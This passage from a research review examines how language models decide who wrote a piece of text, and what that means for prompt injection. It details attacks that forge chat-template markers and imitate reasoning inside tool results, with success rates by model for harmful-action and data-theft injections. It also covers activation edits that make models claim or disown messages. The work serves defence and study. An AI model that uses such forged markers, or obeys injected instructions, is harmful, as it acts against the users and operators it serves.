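The reasoning in the tomato conversation came from gpt-oss-20b itself. A model's own output may be unusually predictable to it, and the probe might respond to that predictability instead of to the style of a role.

Two results count against this. In the test on four models, people wrote the user messages, and those messages kept most of their user score inside tool markers. The imitation reasoning came from a different company's model, yet it scored higher as reasoning than gpt-oss-20b's own. Familiarity may still partly explain why the models' replies kept even more of their scores than the user messages did, since each model had written the replies itself.

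The size of the models is a more serious limit. Ye and colleagues probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and left larger ones to future work. They did test the attack on three bigger open models from Chinese companies, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, where imitation reasoning succeeded 74% to 92% of the time. But those tests didn't include the rewritten versions that would tie the success to style.

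Newer models vary more in how easily they are misled. Edelman and colleagues put the contents of several real messages inside one message and asked models who had sent a part of it. The misleading content fooled Qwen3.5-27B completely and Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever, and GPT-5.4 was in between. Gupta and Tembey used role probes on two other recent models but didn't vary the style. A full repeat of the three-marker test on a current frontier model would be more informative than either study.

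In their June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues add that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitation reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to detect text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning. If so, the models still judge the source by style, only more accurately. A close enough imitation should then still work, whereas a model that relied on markers would reject even a perfect copy.

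### Recognising authors by style

Models can tell a lot about who wrote a text from its style. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models can identify a text's author, whether a person or a particular AI model, from a single sample.

The study used Burrows' Delta, a standard measure of how similarly two writers use common words, to analyze the models' wrong answers. Most of these answers named a writer whose style resembled the real author's. The models weren't simply naming the best-known AI companies when they were unsure.

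Naming an author is a different task from telling a user from a tool, because the models had no role marker that could contradict the style. But the result makes the findings of Ye and colleagues less surprising. A model that can use one sample to tell individual writers apart will have little trouble telling a chat message from a web page, and the same skill will lead it to misidentify the source when someone imitates the right style.

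### A change of language as a boundary

The language a text is written in can also help a model tell sources apart. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting instructions from different roles. They wrote each instruction in one of six languages (English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese) and tested every combination. In one task, the higher-ranked instruction asked for a translation of a passage and the lower-ranked one asked for the answer to a question about it.

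Some models are worse at a task in Hindi than in English even when no instructions conflict. The researchers therefore divided each model's score with the conflict by its score without it. A model that translates correctly 80% of the time without a conflict, and 48% of the time when a lower-ranked instruction interferes, has a compliance rate of 60%.

Models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages, which Moon and colleagues call the language boundary effect. The effect averaged 3.0 percentage points and appeared in 12 of the 13 models. It also appeared in all 15 language pairs, ranging from 2.2 to 4.0 points when averaged over which language had the higher rank, so one especially strong or weak language is unlikely to have produced the result.

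The average combines a small effect for some role conflicts with a larger one for others. A change of language raised compliance by only about 1.5 points when a system instruction conflicted with a user or tool instruction, but it raised compliance from 55.7% to 62.0% when a user's instruction conflicted with one in a tool result. Prompt injections in web pages and emails create this second kind of conflict.

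Moon and colleagues offer the interpretation that a change of language helps models keep the two sources separate. They measured which instruction the models followed and didn't examine attribution directly. A model might equally treat an instruction in another language as less relevant to the task while identifying both sources correctly. Role scores for the same instruction in matching and different languages would help decide between these explanations.

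Which language is used also matters, though probably not mainly because of attribution. Averaged over the three pairings of roles, compliance was about 61% when an English instruction outranked a Hindi one and about 51% when the ranks were reversed. Qwen3-30B showed a similar preference for Chinese, and Mistral-Small for European languages. Models seem to follow instructions more readily in the languages they know best, regardless of the instructions' role. An injection in a model's strongest language can therefore be harder to override even if the model has identified its source correctly.

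## Special tokens as a cue to the source

Rewriting a text leaves its role markers unchanged, so it can't show what the markers contribute. Their contribution is hard to measure because a marker is also a piece of text. If an imitation marker on a web page fools a model, the model may have received either a real special token or ordinary characters that look like one.

*StruQ* (2024), an early defence against prompt injection, trained models on prompts in which special tokens, instead of typed headings, separate instructions from data. With a strict filter on incoming text, every mixture of separators in the study was secure, and models trained with only special tokens as separators did best. But special tokens and typed headings also differ in their characters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a special token.

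### Identical characters, different tokens

Zhan and colleagues isolated it by giving each model the same characters in both forms, as special tokens and as ordinary ones.

They tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent working on a user's task reads a simulated tool result containing an injected instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker named. The researchers wrapped the instruction in imitation markers so that the tool's message seems to end and a system message seems to begin. In earlier work by Chang and colleagues, such wrapping raised attack success on AgentDojo from about 5% to 32%.

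Each case ran in four versions:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Reserved | The markers as genuine special tokens |
| Split | The same characters as ordinary tokens |
| Matched | Genuine special tokens, plus as many extra tokens as in the split version |
| Plain | No markers, only role labels in plain words |

The matched version is there because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, which might change the model's behaviour by itself. To add the same number without touching the markers, the researchers cut some ordinary words in the tool result into unusually small pieces. The matched and split versions then have the same characters and the same length in tokens, and differ only in whether the markers are special tokens. Zhan and colleagues call the difference in attack success between them the identity gap:

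$$\Delta = \text{success}_{\text{matched}} - \text{success}_{\text{split}}$$

They ran 400 cases for each of two kinds of attack, one asking for a harmful action and the other for the user's data.

| Model | Attack | Plain | Split | Matched | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 50.2 |
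| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 0.5 |

On three of the four models, the special tokens made a difference of 39 to 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B, the difference was 8 points for harmful actions and not measurable for data theft. The extra tokens had little effect, since the success rate in the matched version stayed within 1.7 points of the reserved version in every case.

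The large gaps reappeared with other samples of cases, and the researchers got almost the same figures when they ran Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS with different software. Moving the extra tokens right next to the markers mattered only on Llama-3.1, where the gap for harmful actions shrank to 44 points in the worst placement.

### Visible text in Qwen, special tokens in Llama

The advantage of wrapping an instruction in markers has two parts, the effect of the markers as ordinary text and the further effect of making them special tokens:

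$$\text{matched} - \text{plain} = (\text{split} - \text{plain}) + (\text{matched} - \text{split})$$

For harmful actions on Qwen3-8B, the total advantage is 63.0 points (83.4 − 20.4). The text accounts for 54.9 of those points (75.3 − 20.4), or 87%, and the special tokens account for the other 8.1.

On Llama-3.1-8B the total advantage is 97.8 − 51.6 = 46.2 points. The text contributes 39.7 − 51.6 = −11.9 points, so markers in ordinary tokens worked worse than no markers. The special tokens contribute 58.1 points (58.2 before rounding), which is more than the total.

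In a further test, Zhan and colleagues slightly changed the spelling of the split markers without changing their length or number of tokens. Attack success fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and changed by less than 10 points on the other models. Qwen3-8B seems to rely on the exact spelling of its own markers, even in ordinary tokens. Llama-3.1 followed the instruction less often when the ordinary text more closely resembled a real marker. It may have learned to treat such text as a quotation or a forgery, though the experiment doesn't test that.

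A model receives text as tokens rather than characters, so it matters how the marker text is split. When the researchers split the markers into single characters instead of the tokenizer's usual pieces, the gap on Qwen3-8B grew from 8 points to 54. The characters were the same, but the model no longer recognised them as easily. The gap on Qwen3-8B also varied with the wording of the imitation, from about zero to 19 points across three versions, while on Llama-3.1 it stayed between 55 and 62. A small gap on Qwen3-8B therefore means that familiar pieces of marker text can substitute for the special tokens, not that the model ignores the tokens.

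### Replacing the vector behind a token

A model first looks up a vector for each token in a large table, using the token's number only to find the right row. Zhan and colleagues used this to test what the model responds to in a special token. They kept the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the vectors at the positions of the imitation markers.

| Vector at the marker positions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
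|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| A different special token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |

The Llama-3.1 column is more informative because the split version succeeded only 39.8% of the time in this run, leaving a wide gap. Averaging the vectors of the ordinary tokens closed only about a third of that gap, while using the vector of a single similar token closed it completely. On Qwen3-8B, the split version already succeeded 78.2% of the time, so there was little for the replacements to change.

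Ordinary tokens with vectors similar to a special token's can therefore inherit its authority.

Oddly, a different special token works almost as well. The substitute in Llama-3.1 normally marks calls to built-in tools and is not meant to open a message. Llama-3.1 seems to apply a looser version of the correct rule for tracking senders, in which any of several vectors can signal the start of a new message.

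When Zhan and colleagues changed the imitated message from a system message to a user message, the gap on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B moved by less than 3 points. The role name therefore matters little on those two models, where the special tokens mostly signal a boundary. On GLM-4.5, however, the gap for harmful actions was 25 points smaller with a user message, because the split version worked much better when it imitated a user.

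### What instruction tuning adds

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on conversations in which special tokens mark every real boundary between turns. If the model learns from this training to rely on the tokens to tell who wrote what, the base model should rely on them less.

Base models don't stop at the end of a message, so Zhan and colleagues couldn't count successful attacks on them. Instead, they gave both versions of a model the same 200 prompts, supplied the beginning of a tool call, and subtracted the model's score for the user's tool as the next word from its score for the attacker's tool. This difference is the log-odds of the attacker's tool over the user's. The identity gap is how much genuine special tokens raise those log-odds.

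| Model | Gap in the base model | Gap after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

In the base version of Qwen3-8B, the special tokens cut the odds that the model would choose the attacker's tool by more than a third ($e^{-0.46} \approx 0.63$). After tuning, the special tokens roughly doubled those odds ($e^{0.68} \approx 2.0$). The gap rose in all three pairs. The effect of the extra tokens didn't change significantly, so tuning hadn't simply made the models more sensitive to unusual tokens.

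The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. By this measure Seed-OSS-36B has a smaller gap than Qwen3-8B, but in actual attacks its gap was seven times as large. The researchers began every model's tool call in Qwen's format, which Seed-OSS does not use. Starting the call for the model also prevents it from choosing not to call a tool, and much of the difference may lie in that choice.

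Zhan and colleagues attribute the result to where special tokens occur in conversation training. They appear only at real message boundaries, often just before an instruction the model should follow, so a model can learn to respond to the tokens directly. When the same characters appear as ordinary tokens, the model has to infer from the text that a new message has begun.

### Why suppressing the reasoning widens Qwen's gap

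Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, but a setting in its chat template turns this off. With reasoning off, the identity gap for harmful actions grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Attacks with genuine special tokens succeeded slightly more often, while the success rate of the split version fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. In most of the new failures, the model replied without calling a tool. In a run that tested the model with reasoning on and off, the share of such replies to the split version was 25% with reasoning on and 64% with it off.

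Thus only the split version, not the reserved one, depends on the reasoning. This fits the explanation from training, in which the model responds to the special token immediately but has to interpret the marker's text. It may also explain why Qwen3-8B looked so different from Llama-3.1 at first. Both respond strongly to special tokens, but Qwen3-8B can also arrive at the same action another way.

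The role of the reasoning is less certain. The model may mistake the source of the injected text, inferring that a system message has begun. Or reasoning at length about the injected instruction may simply lead the model to follow it. The change in success rates is compatible with either explanation.

The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern more weakly, with the gap rising from 17.6 to 34.7 points. The gap hardly changed on GLM-4.5, because the split version worked only about 12% of the time even with reasoning, so its success rate could not fall much further.

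### Tasks with several steps

A call to the wrong tool doesn't always lead to harm, so Zhan and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the agent's actions achieve the attacker's goal. Over 409 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task, the identity gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. They then used a second set of tasks and added Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and type of task, and in six of them it was statistically significant in every repeat.

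These gaps look smaller than the earlier ones partly because complete attacks are harder. On the banking tasks, attacks on Llama-3.1 succeeded 19.1% of the time in the matched version and 6.7% in the split one. That is a drop of only 12 points, but a relative drop of 65%, similar to the 59% for harmful actions on InjecAgent. On the travel tasks, the success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 30.2% to 4.7%, a relative drop of 84%, compared with 10% on InjecAgent. So even for Qwen3-8B, marker text in ordinary tokens is not always a good substitute for special tokens.

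### An earlier result of no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had already tried splitting the markers in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. They cut each marker into single characters and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would make the attacker's tool call. The probability fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. When they removed the markers' brackets, it dropped to 0.05%. The researchers concluded that the attack relies on a tag-like appearance and not on special tokens.

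Zhan and colleagues applied a measure of this kind to their own cases. Like Deng and colleagues, they kept only those where the attack worked with special tokens and failed in plain words. On Qwen3-8B the average probability barely changed, from 99.998% to 99.860%, which reproduced the earlier finding. But the same split had cut the attack success rate on that model by 54 percentage points. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

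When a probability starts at 99.998%, a large change in the odds can look small. Taken at face value, those two averages for Qwen3-8B correspond to odds of about 50,000 to 1 and 700 to 1 in favour of the attacker's tool. The odds fell by a factor of 70, but the probability fell by only about a seventh of a percentage point. In Zhan and colleagues' version of the measure, the researchers also begin the tool call themselves, so the result shows which tool the model would choose if it made a call, but not whether it would make one.

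The data from Deng and colleagues contain a hint of the hidden change. After the split, the attention from the model's last token to the injected text fell from 10.82 to 6.22 on their scale, though the probability stayed the same.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the null result to this ceiling rather than to an absent effect. The ceiling is enough to explain the result, but it doesn't prove that special tokens would have mattered in the earlier attack, which used markers optimised by a search procedure. One of Zhan and colleagues' alternative imitations succeeded about 94% of the time on Qwen3-8B whether or not its markers were special tokens, although they split those markers in the usual way rather than into single characters.

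### The same ceiling in a second study

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, ran a similar comparison on five open models and at first found a much smaller effect from special tokens. They put the injected instruction in a user message that the model was supposed to process, such as a passage to classify, and imitated the start of a new user message just before the instruction. The instruction alone succeeded 62.4% of the time. Adding the markers in ordinary tokens raised the success rate by 30 points, to 92.8%, and using special tokens instead raised it by only 7 more, to 99.9%.

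Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B. Its special tokens added 58 points in Zhan and colleagues' study and 0.3 in Yang and colleagues'. But Yang and colleagues' version with ordinary tokens had already reached 99.7%, so 0.3 points was the largest possible gain.

Yang and colleagues then added a warning to the system message, telling the model that the user's message was data and that it should ignore any instructions in it. With the warning, Llama-3.1 followed the bare instruction about 4% of the time, compared with 50.0% when the markers were in ordinary tokens and 98.3% when they were special tokens. The gap between the two kinds of markers grew to 48 points, close to Zhan and colleagues' figure. It was 76 points on Ministral-3-8B, but there was almost no gap on gpt-oss-20b, which followed the instruction at least 98% of the time in every version.

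Special tokens can also make an attack less likely to succeed. When Yang and colleagues imitated a system message, without the warning, the attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded 25.7% of the time with special tokens and 90.9% with ordinary ones. They point out that with ordinary tokens, the instruction stays inside the message the model is answering. Special tokens make it seem to belong to an earlier message, and the model often ignores it. This is some of the better evidence that special tokens change how a model divides up the conversation, because if they only made instructions more forceful, they would have raised the success rate.

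### Fitting this together with the evidence on style

The experiments on style and on special tokens each change one cue and hold the other fixed, so their results are compatible even though they seem to conflict. The style experiments rewrite the text of an imitation of a model's reasoning, and the special-token experiments split a marker. They show that each cue matters when the other is fixed, but they don't measure which is stronger. If both cues push a model towards the same decision, the measured effect of one also depends on how often the attack already succeeds without it. For example, a cue that could raise an attack's success rate from 40% to 98% can add at most one percentage point when the other cue has already raised it to 99%.

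Ye and colleagues varied the real markers in some tests by moving user messages into tool markers, and found that the text kept most of its user score. A whole message inside tool markers has a genuine marker only at its edge, perhaps hundreds of tokens from the words in question. Zhan and colleagues' injections with special tokens instead put a new boundary directly in front of the instruction.

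The two groups also studied different sets of models. None of the four that Ye and colleagues probed is from the Llama, GLM or Seed-OSS families, where the identity gap is large, and one is from the Qwen3 family, where marker text matters most. Both Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, but it followed the injected instruction so readily that any effect of its special tokens could not be detected.

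Even so, the identity gap is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim in Ye and colleagues' paper, that to a model "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one". On Llama-3.1, two prompts with exactly the same characters differed in success by 58 points, so the model must be distinguishing them somehow.

A special token might simply make the model more likely to act on an instruction, without the model distinguishing instructions by source. Comparing role scores for the same instruction after genuine markers and after markers split into ordinary tokens would help separate these possibilities.

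Research outside security suggests that real markers affect more than whether a model follows instructions. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) gave models a false claim, worded identically but placed under different roles, and asked them to check the work so far. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own earlier reasoning. Repeating the claim in a user message raised the rejection rate to 60%, but repeating it in a tool result raised the rate to only 3%. Both versions repeat the claim once, so repetition can't explain the difference between them. The tool result did name a calculator as its source, which may have made the arithmetic more believable. Each figure is based on only 30 problems, and on Claude Sonnet 4 the rates for the user and tool versions were nearly the same.

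Attackers do not necessarily need special tokens. Edelman and colleagues report that imitation markers made of ordinary tokens still mislead current models, including closed ones, when the text after them also sounds like a user. Zhan and colleagues could run their comparison only on open models, because most commercial services accept text rather than tokens. Researchers outside the companies that train the leading closed models therefore do not know how much authority special tokens carry in those models.

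## How models tell their own messages from other people's

A model usually wrote the text in the assistant role, but it has no separate memory of doing so. A transformer computes the same activations for a reply whether the model has just generated it or is reading it in a transcript, as long as everything before the reply is the same. The model therefore has to work out which words are its own from evidence in the conversation.

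The evidence a model can use to recognize its own messages includes the assistant marker, the style of the text, and the model's earlier predictions. Just before each word, the activations hold a prediction of what comes next, which the model can later compare with the word that actually followed. In an ordinary chat, all of this evidence agrees. Researchers have separated these kinds of evidence in different experiments, and a model's "own" text means something different in each.

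### One text in three messages

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested the effect of the marker alone. They used 150 short, neutral descriptions without "I" or "you", such as an account of the entries on a ledger page. They put each description in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, using each model's chat template, and kept the rest of the conversation the same. The models hadn't generated these texts, so a text was a model's own only in the sense that the format assigned it to the assistant role.

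The researchers split the activation of each token into parts. For the same token in the assistant (A), user (U) and system (S) versions of a text, the activations at a given layer are

$$h_A = c + u + e_A \qquad h_U = c + e_U \qquad h_S = c + e_S$$

Here $c$ is the part that depends on the content, which all three versions share, and each $e$ is the remainder. The offset $u$, which Li and colleagues call the self-index, appears only when the message is the model's own.

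If the offset is large compared with other effects of the role, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together, with the assistant version far from both. The researchers measure this with a ratio of distances between the versions:

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each, $R_A$ is 0.25. The ratios for the other two roles are computed the same way. A layer has a self-index if the assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three in at least 80% of the 75 test texts. A model has a self-index if any layer after the first third has one.

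Thirteen of 25 open-weight models met this standard. All 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B met it. In that model, the vectors for the words "assistant", "user" and "system" start out almost equally far apart, with a ratio of 0.98, but after the first layer the ratio for the message text is 0.26.

In Qwen3.8-27B, the offset between the assistant version and the others was as large in the last third of the text as in the first, while the difference between the user and system versions halved. Imitation reasoning inside a user message looks more like reasoning as it goes on, perhaps because the effect of the user marker weakens with distance. The effect of the assistant marker may not weaken in the same way, although these texts were only about 60 tokens long.

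### Having a self-index and using it

Li and colleagues also asked each model whether the message came from "you" (the AI assistant), the user or the system. Seven of the 25 models, including Qwen3.8-27B, recognised their own messages. Six had a self-index but didn't recognise their own messages, and the other twelve had no self-index and didn't recognise them either.

No model recognised its messages without a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of all seven falling among the 13 models with an index would be

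$$\binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7} = \frac{1716}{480700} \approx 0.004$$

This treats the seven models as independent, but two are Qwen3.8 models and two are gpt-oss models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the figure suggests.

A model counted as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for them than for anyone else's, so the models that qualified varied widely. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of its own messages and none of the others, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for 17% of its own and up to 5% of the others.

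The results also depend on how the conversation starts. Chats rarely open with an assistant message, so the researchers ran a second version that began with a user's request. Five of 17 models recognised their own messages in that version. One was Gemma-4-31B, which had no self-index in the first version and almost never claimed a message as its own, but had a self-index in the second. In both versions, no model recognised its messages without a self-index.

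### Removing and installing the self-index

To test whether models use the self-index, Li and colleagues found the eight directions at each layer along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most. They then edited the activations by

$$x \leftarrow x + (yB - xB)B^{\top}$$

where $x$ is the activation being edited, $y$ is the activation for the same text in the other role, and $B$ holds the eight directions. The edit gives $x$ the other version's values along those directions and leaves everything else alone. Giving an assistant message the user version's values removes the index, and the reverse installs it in a user message.

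Removal almost eliminated recognition. Installation made all six edited models identify some user messages as their own, but the size of the effect varied greatly. The last three columns show how much of the gap between the two unedited rates each edit closed.

| Model | "You" for assistant message | "You" for user message | Removal | Installation, 8 directions | Installation, 64 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
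| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 107% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 101% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | 60% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% | 88% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 166% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 117% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% | 21% |

The percentages exaggerate some of the differences between models, because each is a share of that model's own gap. MiMo's 126% and gpt-oss-120b's 52% both correspond to the edited model claiming about half of the user's messages as its own. GLM-5.3-Flash is the real exception, claiming only about 3% of user messages with eight directions installed, so its answers must also depend on something else. That could be the role name in the message's header, which the researchers never edited and the model can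 still attend to.

Edits along random directions had little effect on most models, but on MiMo they closed 36% of the gap when used for removal, so the evidence for that model is weaker. The models could still read the message after the edits, and each reported its last number correctly at least 93% of the time.

In the number-guessing game, where the right move depends on who wrote a message, the edits' effects also varied. In 53% of games under one version of the rules and 36% under another, removal stopped gpt-oss-20b from acting as the player who sets the number. Installation made it take that role in 56% and 72% of games where the role belonged to the user. No edit shifted any model's behavior opposite to the intended direction.

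However, how much a model's play shifted didn't track how much its answers shifted. After removal, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning no longer claimed any messages, yet it still played its proper part in every game. After installation, GLM-5.3-Flash hardly ever claimed a user's message, but it took over the user's part in 52% to 66% of games. The answers and the moves draw on overlapping information, but the self-index isn't a single switch that controls both. MiMo and EXAONE provide no evidence either way, because even before editing, their play didn't depend on who wrote the message.

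Who a text is attributed to can also affect how a model judges it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate code more generously when they treat it as their own work, mainly when the code is wrong.

### The formatting around an assistant message

The chat templates make it harder to tell what the models are recognising. For all seven models that recognised their own messages, the template adds something to assistant messages besides the role name. For five of the models, it inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go, and for the two gpt-oss models, it adds a channel label.

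Li and colleagues left the empty block out of Qwen3.8-27B's messages. With reasoning off, the self-index remained in only nine of the 64 layers, all of them early, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning on, the model still identified 63% of its messages as its own. The gpt-oss models depended less on their label. When the researchers hid the label from the rest of the conversation, the rate fell from 0.77 to 0.61 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.97 to 0.94 for gpt-oss-120b.

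The researchers argue that the formatting can't be the whole explanation, because installing the index works in user messages, which have no such formatting. This argument is weak because they found the directions by comparing messages with the formatting to messages without it, so the directions may partly encode its presence. The gpt-oss results are better evidence. So is the result from Gemma-4-31B, which still recognised its messages when a user's request came first, even though its template adds only the role name.

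An empty reasoning block is part of the genuine marker, so a model isn't wrong to rely on it, but it complicates the question of where the self-index comes from. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but lack the index. Li and colleagues conjecture that models acquire it in training, such as agent training, that rewards them for keeping their own records apart from everything else. But the older models' templates also leave out the empty block, and without it Qwen3.8-27B behaves much like them when reasoning is off. Training probably explains the large difference that remains when reasoning is on, where Qwen3.8-27B claims 63% of its messages without the block and the older models claim at most 2%.

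### Recognising text by how it sounds

In most research on self-recognition, researchers give the model no useful marker of who wrote the text. They have a model generate text, then show it the text in a new conversation and ask whether it wrote it. The text counts as the model's own if the same model generated it. *AwarenessBench* (2026) points out that the model can't recall writing the text and can recognize it only by the text's statistical regularities.

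Studies conflict on how well models recognize their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models rarely identified their own text as theirs, and that they did about as well as chance when picking a text's author from ten models. More recent work found that leading models can name an author from one sample, possibly because the models are better. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers pose the question. They tested up to 21 models and found that accuracy was typically higher when a model compared two texts than when it judged one. It was also higher when the texts appeared in a user message than as assistant messages.

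In this design, every candidate text carried an assistant marker, including those by other models, so the marker couldn't show a model which text was its own. When judging a single text in an assistant message, all 12 models tested had an estimated accuracy within five points of chance at telling their own writing from that of an equally capable model. This setup is the closest to a real conversation in which someone has replaced one of the model's replies.

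Some apparent self-recognition is really a preference for good writing. St. Amand and colleagues asked models which of two texts was theirs and, separately, which was better. Depending on the kind of task, the answers to one question explained between 61% and 89% of the variation in the answers to the other. Most models still did slightly better than chance at telling their own text from an equally capable rival's, so quality isn't the only cue.

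Tests with code show that the cues models use to recognize their own writing can be crude. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked five commercial models whether they had written a given program. They averaged each model's accuracy on its own code and on other models' code, so always answering "no" would score 50%. The models scored between 49% and 58%, and GPT-5 never claimed to have written any of the programs.

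When models had to pick their own program out of two, they seemed far better or far worse at it depending on which model wrote the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own code 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, whose programs were usually shorter, but only 32% of the time against GPT-5, whose programs were usually longer. Most of the models were picking the longer, better-documented program. After Barkhordar and Thapa stripped out comments and documentation and renamed the variables, GPT-5's accuracy against Grok 4 Fast fell from 82% to 45%. A simple classifier trained on the same stripped code still scored 94%, so the code still contained evidence of its author that GPT-5 didn't use.

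Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does much better on one-sentence news summaries. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that the model claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed text by people. But it recognises only its usual manner of writing. It later claimed summaries it had written in the character of a librarian with a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. It also disowned famous passages it had memorised, such as Shakespeare, even though it could predict them almost word for word, so predictability alone is not enough to make the model claim a text.

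Training can make a model treat another model's style as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to claim text by a Qwen model as its own. When it later ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher than it had before the training.

*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work that found a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations that researchers can use to make the model claim or disown arbitrary texts. This direction comes from text the model generated, while the self-index comes from text in the assistant role, so it would be useful to know whether the two overlap.

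### Marker and likeness together

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) varied both formatting markers and surface style in one experiment. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. The answers appeared in assistant messages, in user messages or without a template. The researchers measured the entropy of the model's predictions instead of asking it about authorship. Entropy is low when the model assigns most of the probability to one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

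Entropy was lower for the model's own text in all three formats, and the assistant marker lowered it further, so the text and the marker each have an effect without the other. This fits the finding that models' replies keep most of their assistant score even when placed inside tool markers. Each of five models had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the effect of authorship isn't specific to Llama's prose. This effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size.

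Llama's base version showed almost none of this. In the OLMo-3 family, whose intermediate versions are public, the first stage of conversation training lowered entropy for the model's own text only inside assistant messages. The next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, extended the effect to the other formats.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

Many interfaces let a developer write the beginning of a model's reply, or all of it. The developer's words then get the same assistant marker as words the model generated.

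Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. The word had the genuine marker for the model's own messages, and a single word has hardly any style, so the model must have judged by whether the word fitted what came before.

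A model could judge whether a reply was its own by working out again what it would have said, or by checking what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey forced Claude Opus 4.1 to reply "bread", but first added the activation pattern for "bread" to the activations for the original sentence. The model then disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern for a different word had less effect, and adding the "bread" pattern after the reply didn't work. The model's judgment therefore depends partly on activations from before the reply, which suggests that it treats a reply as its own when the reply matches what it was about to say.

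The added pattern may instead have changed how the model understood the sentence, so that "bread" became a natural association. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, but that rules out only the crudest version of this explanation.

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to think of a food, and in some runs they forced its answer to begin with "haggis". After the answer was complete, they replaced the stored activations for the user's prompt with those for a prompt that asked about haggis directly, leaving the answer and its activations unchanged. Before the swap, the model reported that forced openings were forced with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. After the swap, the probability was below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite swap could make the model report that an opening was forced when it was not.

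This shows that the model compares its answer with something stored at the user's prompt. The stored information could be an intention, but a prompt about haggis also makes haggis the correct answer, so the model may instead be checking whether the reply suits the request. Either way, the check doesn't use the signals behind the entropy effect. The model's verdict didn't change when the researchers applied only the part of the swap along those signals.

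Style matters again when the inserted text is longer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual answer to harmless questions, such as whether it prefers independent or blockbuster games. They then asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never said yes about replies it had written itself.

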